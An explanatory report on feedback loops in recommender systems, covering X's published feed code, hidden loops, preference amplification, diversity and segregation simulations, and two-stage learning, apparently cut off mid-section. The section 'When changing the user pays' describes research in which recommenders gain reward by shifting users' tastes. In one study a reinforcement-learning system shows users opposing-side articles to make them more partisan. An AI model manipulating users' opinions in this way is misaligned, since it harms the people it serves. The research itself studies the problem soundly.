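# Feedback Loops and Emergent Behaviour in Multi-Agent Recommender Systems

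## What is a multi-agent recommender system, and what is a feedback loop?

A recommender system is software that selects items for a particular person from a collection too large to browse. The items may be posts, videos, products or other people. Large services usually divide this job among several models. On YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest, for example, several fast models narrow the catalogue to a short list of candidates, and a slower, more accurate model chooses which of those to show the user (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021, *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*).

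The fast models are candidate generators (Hron and colleagues call them nominators), and the slow one is the ranker. Both are learned components, meaning models that engineers fit to data and keep updating. A multi-agent recommender system is a service, or group of services, in which several learned components act on the same users, items or data. The data come from people's reactions to what these components show them. If a service shows someone cycling videos for a week, that week's records will be about cycling videos, whatever else the person might have enjoyed. Recommendations therefore shape the data that the components are later fitted to. This is a feedback loop, and a multi-agent system has several of them involving the same people.

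### One request through X's feed

The social network X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it publishes much of its recommendation code. The company released a first version in March 2023 and a rewritten one in January 2026, then updated the rewrite in May and August. Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* that the August release covers the core ranking code and the filters for problematic content. With the May code, X (2026) published a description of what happens each time somebody opens the For You feed.

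The system first gathers the viewer's recent likes, replies and other engagement, the accounts and topics they follow, and a record of the posts it has already served them. Two main sources then supply candidate posts. A store called Thunder looks up recent posts from accounts the viewer follows, which requires no learned model. A learned candidate generator called Phoenix Retrieval searches everything else. One neural network turns the viewer's features and history into a list of numbers, u, and another turns each post i into a list of the same length, v_i. The system returns the posts with the largest dot product u · v_i. This stage can cover a huge catalogue because dot products take little compute and, as Hron and colleagues point out, a platform can typically compute the item side in advance.

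Real pipelines can have many more generators than this. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used the code X released in 2025 to trace the previous version of the system. They found about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. Together with posts from followed accounts, these made a pool of some 1,700 candidates per request. Engineers also add generators to systems that are already running. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), which is unrelated to X, describes how TikTok teams added a retrieval model for one category of content to the live app. After two launches, engagement with that category had risen by about 4.1% and overall engagement by about 0.01%.

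Back on X, filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen and anything from blocked authors. What survives goes to the ranker, a transformer (the neural-network design behind language models) that X adapted from its Grok model. For every post it estimates the probability of fifteen actions, from liking and replying to blocking the author. A weighted sum turns the estimates into one number:

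score = Σ w_k · P(action k)

Actions such as muting and reporting carry negative weights.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities, which are forecasts, from the weights, which are the platform's own judgement of what each reaction is worth. In the 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Li and Gao note that X reduced the reply's weight to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026.

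Suppose a question to readers has a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 1% of a reply, while a holiday photograph has chances of 20%, 3% and 0.2%. Under the 2023 weights, the question scores higher, 0.205 to 0.157. If only the reply weight changes, to 5.0, the photograph scores higher, 0.14 to 0.12. The records will then fill up with reactions to photographs, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

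Re-ranking rules then adjust the order. X lowers the scores of further posts by the same author so that one account does not fill the feed, and it also adjusts the scores of posts from outside the viewer's network. The top posts go through one more check for spam, violence and similar problems. The feed then appears with advertisements and suggested accounts mixed in.

Then the person reacts or scrolls past. The system records what it showed and how users responded in an interaction log, which affects later recommendations in two ways. The new likes and replies are already part of the viewer's history at the next request, so the ranker produces different scores with the same parameters. More slowly, engineers retrain the models on the accumulated log. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, an analysis of the 2023 release, attributes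 a post's reach to such a feedback loop between users and algorithm.

The log records reactions only to the few posts that passed every stage, so it contains nothing about posts that Phoenix Retrieval never returned. A ranker trained on this log reflects the generator's selection patterns as well as the audience's tastes. X designed its ranker so that candidates in the same request cannot affect each other's scores. This prevents one kind of interaction within a request, but it does not prevent interaction through the log over several weeks.

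### The other models that reach the same person

X's models affect a user's experience outside the feed too. X's older repository, last updated in September 2025, lists a service that suggests accounts to follow, classifiers that look for abusive or sexual content, and a notification service with its own two rankers, one of which predicts whether the user will open a notification and engage with it. The 2026 code includes a group of models called Grox, which detect spam, categorize posts and help enforce content policy. It also has a module that places advertisements, taking into account how sensitive the surrounding posts are.

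One component these services share is TweepCred, which rates each account's reputation from 0 to 100 by running PageRank, a method Google devised for ranking web pages, on the graph of who follows whom. Bekavac and Mayer found that in the 2025 code, the feed's ranking model takes this score as an input, the search engine can filter on it, and the follow-suggestion service uses it to choose which of a person's recent follows to start from.

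Connections of this kind can form loops that nobody intended. Suppose a user follows a suggested account on X. The follow adds a new author to Thunder's pool, which changes the candidates the ranker has to order. Engineers later refit the ranker on a log that includes the user's reactions to those candidates. The ranker also influences the follow list, since one of its fifteen predictions is the chance that the viewer will follow a post's author. It therefore helps determine which candidates it will receive some days later.

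When a moderation classifier removes a post, users can no longer react to it, so the log and the next training set contain less data about similar posts, whether or not the removal was right. The 2025 code can link moderation and ranking more directly, because labels that the Grok language model attaches to posts can both drive filters and serve as inputs to the ranker, though this layer is off by default. Revising the labelling model could therefore change both what people see and the ranker's inputs.

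Published code shows that such links exist but provides very little evidence of how strong they are. Bekavac and Mayer could not determine from the 2025 release which parts of the code run in production, how often a given mechanism is triggered, or what difference it makes to anyone's feed.

### Three meanings of "multi-agent"

In artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly anything that takes in information and acts on it to pursue some objective. This definition is so broad that people use "multi-agent recommender" for three quite different arrangements.

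The systems described so far consist of several models inside one platform. The models share an owner, and often a log, but each has its own training objective. The term "multi-agent" also fits several services that share users. Someone who watches TikTok on the train and reads X at lunch brings to X a mood, and perhaps an interest, that TikTok's models helped form. X's log records the resulting clicks but not TikTok's influence on them, and engineers at one company can't retrain the other's models or inspect its data.

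In its newest usage, the term "multi-agent recommender system" refers to language-model agents that exchange messages. For example, a shopper's assistant might describe what the shopper wants to a store's agent and exchange several messages with it before the shopper sees anything. Formal definitions of these systems differ and are discussed later. X's ranker is descended from Grok, but it is not one of these systems because it turns a user's history and some posts into probabilities and doesn't write messages.

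This reference covers all three, but findings about one do not necessarily apply to the others. For example, two models in one pipeline may share a log, a release calendar and a team that can freeze one model for a month, while two rival companies share none of these.

### Direct and hidden feedback loops

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data that it, or another model, later learns from. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, distinguishes loops that run through one model from loops that run through two.

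In a direct feedback loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data, as X's ranker does. Engineers can at least find such a loop, because the log contains both what the ranker chose and how people responded. They can also weaken it, for example by showing some items at random or keeping some of the data free from the model's influence.

A hidden feedback loop passes through the world or another model, so no single component's records show it. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a web page on which one system selects products and another selects related reviews. To extend their example, suppose the product team ships a new model and shoppers begin to see cheaper headphones. Shoppers worry about the quality of cheap headphones, so they click more on reviews that mention breakages. The review team retrains its model on those clicks, and such reviews move up the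 page. Sales of the cheap headphones then fall, and the product model, once retrained, shows something else. The review team's log records the change in clicks but not its cause, and either team could test its own model on its own data and find nothing wrong.

"Hidden" here refers to what a component's records leave out. The systems can have different owners. Sculley and colleagues also mention two investment companies whose stock-prediction models affect each other through the market.

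Hron and colleagues also distinguish human–algorithm interaction from algorithm–algorithm interaction. Human–algorithm interaction occurs between a recommender and its audience, and they place many familiar complaints in this category, including polarization, misinformation and filter bubbles. A two-stage design adds algorithm–algorithm interaction. The generators limit what the ranker can choose from, with no human in between, and the ranker determines which candidates reach the user and can therefore produce feedback. A generator may propose a good item many times and receive no data about it because the ranker scored other items higher. In experiments described later, Hron and colleagues found that such interactions substantially affect the whole system's performance.

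The distinction between direct and hidden loops does not match the distinction between human–algorithm and algorithm–algorithm loops. In the headphones case, two algorithms disturb each other's learning, but only through people's decisions about what to click.

### When is an effect emergent?

In this report, an effect is emergent if it appears when components learn together and is absent when each learns while the others stay fixed. This is narrower than common usage, where "emergent" often means little more than surprising.

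For two components, A and B, checking this takes four runs with the same starting models and comparable users. Let Y be some outcome for users, and let the subscripts record whether A and B go on learning (1) or stay fixed (0). The runs then give Y₀₀, Y₁₀, Y₀₁ and Y₁₁. In the clean case Y₁₀ and Y₀₁ both look like Y₀₀, and only Y₁₁ differs. Real results will usually be messier, with some change in every run, and the quantity to look at is then what remains of the joint change after subtracting the separate ones:

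I = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

Suppose the outcome is the number of different topics in a person's weekly feed. The feed has 20 topics when neither model learns, 19 when only A learns, 18 when only B learns, and 11 when both learn. The separate losses add up to 3 topics, but the joint loss is 9. The other 6 are lost because both models learn at once, so I is −6.

A fixed component keeps choosing items with its old parameters but stops updating. Switching it off altogether would instead measure how much the service depends on having it. The runs need to last through several rounds of retraining so that the loops have time to close. Each additional component doubles the number of combinations, so a complete answer for ten components would need 1,024 runs. In practice, anyone applying the test has to pick a few components and leave the rest alone.

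Under this definition, an emergent effect can be good or bad. For example, two models might correct each other's errors. The most common kind of evidence from real platforms is a comparison between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. That comparison changes many components at once, which makes it hard to satisfy the test.

### What can happen to users

Platforms closely monitor system metrics such as clicks and time spent. A user-level effect is a change in what a person sees, does, prefers or suffers, whether or not those metrics change. Four such effects are relevant here.

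Narrower exposure means that a person encounters fewer topics, authors or points of view. It is easy to confuse with popularity concentration, which describes the whole catalogue and means that attention or purchases gather on a small share of items. If everyone moves towards the same hundred songs, concentration rises, but a listener who used to play only one band now hears more variety.

Preferences can also shift, so that people come to want or believe different things. Clicks alone are poor evidence of this, because they change with the selection on offer even when tastes don't. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found better evidence in an experiment on X, where political attitudes shifted among people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. The experiment compared whole feeds, so it cannot show whether the ranker, the candidate generators or the way they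 learned from each other caused the shift.

Recommender systems can show people harmful content, such as abuse, falsehoods and material that encourages self-harm. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes 1,120 artificial accounts that researchers ran on X during the 2024 US presidential election. The For You feed showed these accounts significantly more toxic posts than the chronological Following feed.

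That average hid a difference between groups. The algorithm raised the amount of toxic content by about 80% for left-leaning accounts but made no significant difference for right-leaning ones. This introduces the idea of separation between groups, where different kinds of people end up with different material and less and less in common.

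## How does a single recommender's feedback loop affect its users?

A single recommender that learns from users' reactions to its own recommendations can change what they see, even when no other model is involved. This effect is the baseline for judging any interaction between components.

Suppose a user likes cycling and cooking videos equally and clicks on half the videos shown from each topic. A simple recommender shows one video a day from whichever topic has more recorded clicks, and tosses a coin when the counts are level. On the first day the coin picks cycling, and the user clicks, which puts cycling ahead. Cooking can't gain a click without being shown, so the system shows only cycling from then on. After 100 days the log contains about 50 clicks on cycling and none on cooking. With a different coin toss, those counts could just as easily have been reversed.

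This person's tastes haven't changed, but the log looks like that of somebody who cares only about cycling. Showing cooking videos now and then helps, provided that the engineers compare clicks per showing rather than total clicks. If cooking appears on one day in ten, the log might contain 45 clicks from 90 cycling videos and 5 clicks from 10 cooking videos. Cycling has nine times as many clicks, but the person clicked on half the videos shown in each topic, which correctly indicates that they are equally interested in both.

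### Luck and popularity

Burghardt and Lerman (2022), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, studied the same problem with 4,000 simulated users and 200 items. Each user has a fixed probability of choosing each item. Part of that probability depends on how well the item's features match the user's tastes. The rest, β, is the chance that the user picks the item for reasons unrelated to its qualities. At each step the recommender offers every user one item they haven't seen, records whether the user chooses it, and retrains. It uses matrix factorization, a method that represents each user and item as a short list of numbers and predicts choices by multiplying the lists.

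Every run began with a random 0.1% of the possible user–item pairs. When the system always offered the item with the highest predicted chance of success, the same item could be popular in one run and unpopular in another. The results differed more between runs when β was higher. Each run also used newly drawn user preferences, but Burghardt and Lerman report that keeping the preferences the same made no significant difference.

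The simplest case, with one number per user and one per item, shows why this happens. The system predicts a score by multiplying the user's number by the item's number, so it ranks the items in the same order for every user. It then recommends the same item to all 4,000 users, based on very little early data.

Burghardt and Lerman then had the system sometimes offer a random item. Popularity became much more consistent between runs and matched users' real preferences more closely. Users also chose more of what they saw, because the better data improved the other recommendations. In these runs every user eventually receives all 200 items, so luck affects only which items get attention first. That would not hold on a service with millions of items, where no user sees them all.

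If two identical runs can produce different hits, researchers need to repeat each combination of learning and fixed components in the four-run test of emergence described earlier. Otherwise, they can't tell an interaction from a lucky start.

### When exposure changes tastes

Users in those simulations have fixed preferences. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let preferences move. In their model, a number μ_t(a) describes a user's interest in item a at time t. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% when μ is 0, 88% when it is 2 and 12% when it is −2. In their simulations, each showing of the item then changes the user's interest:

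μ_{t+1}(a) = μ_t(a) + δ(a) after a click

μ_{t+1}(a) = μ_t(a) − δ(a) after no click

If δ is 0.01 for an item, a user at μ = 2 clicks it 88% of the time, so the average change per showing is 0.01 × (0.88 − 0.12), or about 0.008 upwards. At μ = −2, the average change is the same size but downwards. Mild interest or dislike therefore tends to become strong.

Jiang and colleagues measure how far a user's interests have moved by the distance ‖μ_t − μ_0‖, the square root of the summed squared changes across all items. Interests are weakly degenerate if, with probability 1, this distance eventually exceeds any given limit, even if it sometimes shrinks again. They are strongly degenerate if the distance goes to infinity, so that it eventually stays above any given limit. Clicks on the affected items then become almost certain or almost impossible.

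Jiang and colleagues distinguish echo chambers from filter bubbles, although people often use the terms interchangeably. They define an echo chamber as the effect of repeated exposure on a user's interest, and a filter bubble as the system's selection of limited content. To study the echo chamber alone, they imagine a system that has only one item and shows it for ever. This system makes no selection, so any drift in the user's interest must come from how the user responds.

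They prove that weak degeneracy follows from mild conditions. Roughly, it is enough that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above some threshold and some chance of falling when it is below it. Strong degeneracy also requires steps of limited size and an average push towards the extremes that doesn't fade. When these conditions hold, the recommender controls only how fast degeneracy happens, unless it eventually stops showing the item.

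They may not hold for real people. Jiang and colleagues also work out a simpler version in which interest μ follows μ_{t+1} = (1 + k)μ_t + b. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k however often the item appears. Someone who tires of a song after hearing it thirty times is closer to the second case. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the dynamics of real users' interests are typically unknown, and interests are hard to observe.

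In a simulation by Jiang and colleagues, the speed at which a user's interests changed depended on how the recommender chose items. The system showed five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps, and the study compared five ways of choosing them. Interests changed most slowly when items were chosen at random. They changed faster under two standard algorithms that balance exploring new items against repeating successful ones, and faster still under an "oracle" with exact data on the user's current interests. They changed fastest under an oracle with data on which items would change the user's interests most quickly. Every method except random choice soon narrowed both the feed and the user's strongest interests to about five items.

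Accuracy offers no protection here, because a more accurate model finds the self-reinforcing items sooner. A little random noise sped up the first oracle's drift by leading it to items that reinforced themselves faster than the ones it already favoured. More noise slowed the drift. The best remedy was continual exploration combined with a steady supply of new items, so that no item had to appear indefinitely. Both oracles still drifted to extremes, no matter how quickly the catalogue grew.

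### A recommender that generalizes between items

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this model leaves out how real recommenders work. It treats items as independent, so the system learns nothing about one cycling video from a click on another. They instead use matrix factorization, which represents the user by a list of numbers u and an item by a list x. The system computes the score s = u · x and predicts a positive reaction with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It is more likely to show items with higher scores.

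The user's true probability of reacting positively differs slightly from the prediction:

π(x) = σ(s) + γ · α · r(s), where r(s) = K · s · e^(−s²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity to influence, α keeps the result between 0 and 1, and K is a constant of about 2.33. The extra term is positive for items with positive scores and negative for the others. It is largest for moderate opinions and shrinks for strong ones, on the reasoning that people with firm views are harder to influence.

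For an item with a score of 0.7 and a user with γ = 0.5, the system predicts a positive reaction 67% of the time but gets one 83% of the time. It raises the score to match, but the user again reacts positively more often than predicted, so the score rises again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, every expected update lengthens the user's preference vector u. The only fixed point is u = 0, which represents a user with no preferences, and even the slightest preference moves u away from it.

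The proof depends heavily on how it models users. It assumes that a user with any preference is always slightly more extreme than the system's prediction, so the prediction can never match the user. The theorem shows what follows if people behave this way, but not how fast the amplification happens.

Kalimeris and colleagues then simulated a catalogue of 100,000 items containing a small amount of problematic material, and users who were initially somewhat inclined towards it. The material's share of recommendations still rose over time when it was reduced from 1% of the catalogue to 0.1%. Ordinary items with similar features acted as a bridge to it. Making the system adjust more slowly to each user reaction weakened the effect.

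They also tried a remedy on Facebook's video recommender. For users whose recommendations had averaged over 25% borderline nudity for a week, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. The experiment ran for three weeks with 37,000 people in each group. The treated group saw progressively less of this material than the control group, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This is good evidence that showing less of it didn't reduce engagement. But the experiment didn't measure preferences separately from exposure and interactions, so it doesn't show that the recommender had changed anyone's tastes to begin with.

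### Does a person's consumption become more varied or less?

Other researchers study what users consume, leaving aside changes in taste. They use closed-loop simulations, in which simulated users respond to recommendations and the model is retrained on their responses. A central parameter is the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently.

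*The urban impact of AI* (Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo, 2026) bases its simulation on the check-ins of 1,083 people in New York on Foursquare, an app for recording visits to places. The simulation keeps the type of venue in each check-in, such as a restaurant, and chooses which venue of that type the user visits. The recommender retrains weekly. When users choose for themselves, they follow a standard model of human movement that mixes returning to places they have visited with exploring new ones.

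The main measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when visits are spread evenly over venues and approaches 1 when a few venues get nearly all of them. With a neural recommender called MultiVAE, individuals spread their visits more evenly on average. Their mean Gini fell from about 0.2 without recommendations to about 0.09 when they always followed them. Across the city, however, the Gini rose by about 47%, to 0.7, because people were leaving their usual venues for the same popular ones.

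ItemKNN, which recommends places similar to those a person already visits, was an exception and slightly reduced the citywide Gini. The results for Tokyo were similar to those for New York.

Using Amazon purchase histories, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* that individuals' purchases became more varied while demand concentrated on fewer products. Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox. It is in tension with the work on filter bubbles, in which individuals' choices become less varied.

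The same group reconsidered it a few months later in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They simulated 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 listeners on the music service Last.fm for two years, with monthly retraining. They tested eight recommenders at five adoption rates from 0 to 1, and tracked diversity throughout each simulation as well as at the end.

At any fixed adoption rate, individual diversity fell over time on both datasets and under all eight recommenders. But at the end of the two years, individuals with higher adoption rates generally had more varied consumption than those with lower rates. The difference was large on Last.fm and small on Amazon, where diversity dipped slightly at intermediate rates under some recommenders.

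Both can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose that over two years, a listener who ignores recommendations goes from an individual Gini of 0.50 to 0.60, while a listener who always follows them goes from 0.30 to 0.45. Tracking each person over time shows that both listen to less varied music than before. A researcher who compares the two people only in the final month sees 0.60 against 0.45 and concludes that recommendations increase variety.

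The recommender can't have caused all of the decline over time, because the decline appeared at every adoption rate, including zero. Simulated users who choose for themselves draw 40% of their options from their own past favourites and another 40% from what is popular with everyone, and such habits can narrow consumption without a recommender. Measuring how much the recommender adds would require comparing the rates of decline, which were broadly similar across adoption rates.

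The individual Gini is also limited because it covers only the items a person has consumed. Someone who plays two artists fifty times each scores a perfect 0, the same as someone who plays ten artists ten times each. Barlacchi and colleagues noticed this problem with the recommender SpectralCF. On Last.fm, its apparent gain in individual diversity came from listeners dividing their time differently among artists they already played, not from exploring more.

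How concentrated popularity became depended on both the algorithm and the market. On Amazon, the Gini coefficient for total demand under SpectralCF rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In one example, raising adoption from 0.2 to 0.8 increased purchases of coffee by 36% and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. Under three of the recommenders, the overlap between different people's purchases more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption. The changes on Last.fm were much smaller.

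### Restaurants in four American cities

Unlike a song recommendation, a restaurant recommendation to one diner changes whom other diners meet. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) simulates this effect in the metropolitan areas of Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. The simulation uses location data from 2016 and 2017 for 4,000 to 8,000 residents per area, drawn equally from four income groups based on the median income of each resident's home neighbourhood.

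Residents keep their real schedules, and the simulation changes only where they go for food. On each food trip, the system recommends up to 20 venues that are within travelling distance and still have room. The resident picks one, with higher-scoring venues more likely to be chosen. Every week the system retrains on the previous four months of visits. Weng and colleagues simulated about three years with each of four algorithms.

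They also ran a control in which each algorithm learned once from the original visits and then stayed fixed. In the earlier notation, the control gives Y₀₀ and the retrained system gives Y₁₀, so the difference between them is the effect of one component's learning.

By the end of the simulation, 21% to 71% of the venues that residents had originally visited were getting no visits from simulated residents, compared with 5% to 30% in the control, which had no retraining. A typical case is Boston under UR-POI, an algorithm that recommends the places a person has visited most. There, 45.8% of venues went unvisited with retraining and 15.1% without it, so retraining accounts for (45.8 − 15.1)/45.8, or 67%, of the loss. This share was between 55% and 75% across all areas and algorithms. A venue that has a few bad months drops out of the training data, and the system then stops recommending it.

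An "unvisited" place has not necessarily closed, because the simulated residents are a sample of the population and the simulation leaves everyone else's visits unchanged. Still, the losses were worst in neighbourhoods that were already quiet, and somewhat worse in poorer ones.

To measure segregation, Weng and colleagues calculate what share of a person's exposure to others comes from each income group, τ_q, and compare it with an even split:

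S = ⅔ × Σ |τ_q − ¼|

The result is 0 for a perfectly even mix and 1 for someone who meets only one group. Someone whose exposure is split 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% across four groups scores 0.2.

UR-POI, the algorithm that best predicted people's past behaviour, left residents 15% to 21% more segregated than their actual visits did. In Boston, the average segregation score rose from 0.291 to 0.353. UR-POI is accurate because people return to familiar places, but repeatedly sending them back reduces the mix of people they meet. Retraining caused about three quarters of the increase.

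Of the other three algorithms, ItemKNN left segregation about where it was, and the two that rely more on other people's visits reduced it. One of those two, UserKNN, also left the most venues empty, because it sent everybody to the same places. In Boston, choosing restaurants at random from those within reach gave the lowest segregation of all, so distance alone can't explain the result.

The proposed remedy adjusts the ranking without replacing the algorithm. It gives each venue a new score:

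new score = (1 − λ) × algorithm's score + λ × bonus for being unpopular

The bonus is 1/log(2 + n), where n is the number of residents who visited in the last four months, and both parts are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Weng and colleagues tested this in Boston with λ set as high as possible without losing more than 15% of predictive accuracy. The number of unvisited venues fell by 54% to 75%, depending on the algorithm. Segregation fell by 4% to 14% under three algorithms and rose by about 1% under the fourth. Under UR-POI, segregation was still 13% above its actual level.

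A more personalized remedy, which matched the share of unpopular venues to each resident's own history, had very little effect. Most people have visited few unpopular venues, so a list based on their history contains few such venues.

Anyone choosing a recommender by a standard accuracy test would reject the successful remedy, since it lowers accuracy and its benefits appear only after people have followed the recommendations. They would also choose UR-POI over ItemKNN, although switching to ItemKNN lowers accuracy by only 4% to 5% and improves both outcomes in all four areas.

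The main weakness is that residents in these simulations always follow the recommendations. When Weng and colleagues lowered the adoption rate in Boston, fewer venues went unvisited, but the algorithms' ranking by segregation stayed the same. The sizes of these effects are therefore best read as estimates for residents who rely completely on recommendations. A larger problem, discussed later, is how well any simulated user can represent a real one.

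### When changing the user pays

In the simulations above, users' tastes or habits change as a side effect of the system predicting what they will choose. A different problem arises when training itself favours models that change people.

A recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can do better by improving its predictions or by making its users easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call the second route auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a model's input data caused by the model's own behaviour. The shift can alter what existing users like or who uses the service, for example by driving moderate readers away from a news site.

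An incentive to cause such a shift can exist without affecting what a model learns. If training rewards only the next click, the model isn't rewarded for making next month's clicks easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden and show that changing the training method can reveal it.

In one of their tests, a learner plays a small game in which it either cooperates or defects each round. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. Training counts only the current round, so a learner that behaves as intended should always defect. With ordinary training, the learner did so.

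They then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, many learners now cooperated. A learner that had cooperated in the previous round was receiving the benefit when the learners were compared, so it looked better and was copied. Selection rewarded long-term planning even though no individual learner's training did. A company that tests several short-sighted recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the best engagement could create a similar pressure.

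Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. In it, showing a story to one type of user always increases that type's interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see become less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. This happened only with models above 60% accuracy. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked well in the small tests but failed in the news service.

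The paper stresses that the users in this experiment drift because the researchers programmed them to. It finds that a different training method can increase the drift even though the measure of success stays the same.

Reinforcement learning can make the incentive to change users explicit, because it trains a system to maximise its total reward over a sequence of actions. If the reward is engagement, the system is rewarded for recommendations that change a person's opinions in ways that lead to more clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call this user tampering in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*.

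Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a system that recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation has five kinds of user. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a rate of 75%. Some studies of social media have found an effect in this direction, though the simulated version is much simpler.

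The system was trained with Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term value of each action. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. It could then show left-wing articles to these more partisan users. It learned to exploit every user type except the centrist in this way.

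Suppose seven right-wing articles are enough to bring a strong-left user up to the 75% limit. Each gets 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing article would, for a total loss of 2.1. If 16 articles remain, each now gets an extra 0.35 expected clicks, or 5.6 in total, so the net gain is 3.5 clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between tampering that a system could learn and tampering that it actually exploits. Tampering is learnable if the system can influence the user's opinions and would gain reward by doing so. The system exploits it if, in any situation, its behaviour differs from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions. Researchers can simulate that world by switching off the rule that changes users, but a platform can't do this with real people.

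## How do the stages of one recommender disrupt each other's learning?

The recommenders in the simulations above could choose from their whole catalogue. In a two-stage system, each stage limits the data that the other learns from, so an error in one stage can remove the data that would have corrected the other.

Engineers have usually trained the stages separately, according to *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (Raja, Vats and colleagues, 2025). *Two-Stage Session-based Recommendations with Candidate Rank Embeddings* (Sánchez Rodríguez, Wu and Khandwawala, 2019) describes a typical case at the fashion retailer Zalando. A generator listed 100 products for the "similar items" row on a product page, and the team trained a ranker to predict which one the customer would click. They left out examples where the clicked product was missing from the 100, since a ranker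 can't choose a product it doesn't have. As a result, the ranker learned nothing from the generator's misses.

### A niche video over three rounds of retraining

Suppose a platform has a video about repairing antique clocks, and 1,000 of its users would each have a 20% chance of clicking on it. Other videos in their feeds get clicks 10% of the time, so ideally all 1,000 would see it. The generator lists it for 200 of them. The ranker has little data on clock videos and estimates a 5% chance of a click, so the video beats the other candidates for only 20 people, four of whom click.

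Engineers then retrain both models. Four clicks are few compared with the thousands that popular videos have, so the generator now lists the clock video for only 50 people. The ranker raises its estimate to 8%, because four clicks from 20 showings is a good rate but a small sample. It shows the video to ten people, and two click.

After the second retraining, the generator lists the video for ten people. The ranker shows it to three, and none of them happens to click. After the third retraining, the generator doesn't list it for anyone. The ranker's estimate had been improving, but the ranker will now get no more data about the video.

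Correcting the ranking model at this point would change nothing, because the ranker no longer receives the video. Correcting the generator would work better. The ranker's low estimate would limit how many people saw the video at first, but their reactions would gradually raise the estimate.

### A good ranker can stop a generator from learning

The ranker in that example started with a poor estimate. *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) shows that a generator can get stuck even when the ranker's estimates are perfect.

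Their example has three items, A, B and C, with average rewards of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75. One generator can propose only A, and the other can propose B or C. Both stages use LinUCB, an algorithm that adds a bonus to an item's estimated reward when the estimate is uncertain, so that unfamiliar items get tried. The ranker already has enough data to estimate all three rewards correctly, but the generators start with none.

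When the second generator proposes C, the ranker shows it, and the generator's estimate for C becomes more certain. B still has a large bonus, so the generator proposes B next. The ranker correctly ranks A above B, so no user sees B and its bonus never shrinks. The generator therefore keeps proposing B most of the time. Users mostly get A when they could have had C, a loss of 0.25 per recommendation.

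The proposed remedy is to copy the ranker's estimate and its level of certainty to the generator whenever the generator's own estimate for the item it proposed is less certain. In simulations of this example, giving the ranker more data in advance made the ordinary system worse but improved the system that used the remedy.

This deadlock isn't emergent in the sense defined earlier, because it appears even when the ranker is effectively fixed and only the generators learn. Hron and colleagues point out that if both stages had started with the same data and features, the system would have behaved exactly like a single LinUCB recommender, which is close to optimal. The deadlock comes from one stage having learned far more than the other, which is common in practice because platforms often keep a ranker running for much longer than a new generator.

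### How much does each stage lose?

In their 2021 paper on component interactions, Hron and colleagues measure performance by regret, the difference between the reward from the best possible item and the reward from the item shown. They split the total in two:

generator regret = Σ (best item in the catalogue − best candidate)

ranker regret = Σ (best candidate − item shown)

If the best item in the catalogue would earn 0.9, the best candidate would earn 0.6 and the ranker shows an item that earns 0.5, the generators account for 0.3 of the loss and the ranker for 0.1.

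They compared one-stage and two-stage systems in a simplified setting. Each generator proposed one item from its own part of the catalogue, called its pool, and the ranker showed one of the proposals. All the models were linear, meaning they predicted rewards as a weighted sum of features. The ranker used every feature, but each generator used only a random subset, to imitate real platforms, which need models that take less computation at this stage. After each round, every model learned from the item shown and its reward.

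The first set of experiments used artificial data, with 10 to 10,000 items, 2 to 20 generators and 1,000 rounds. The second used Amazon product reviews and their category labels, with a reward of 1 for a correct match and 0 otherwise, over 5,000 rounds. About 10.7% of the possible matches were correct. Hron and colleagues repeated each setting with 30 random seeds.

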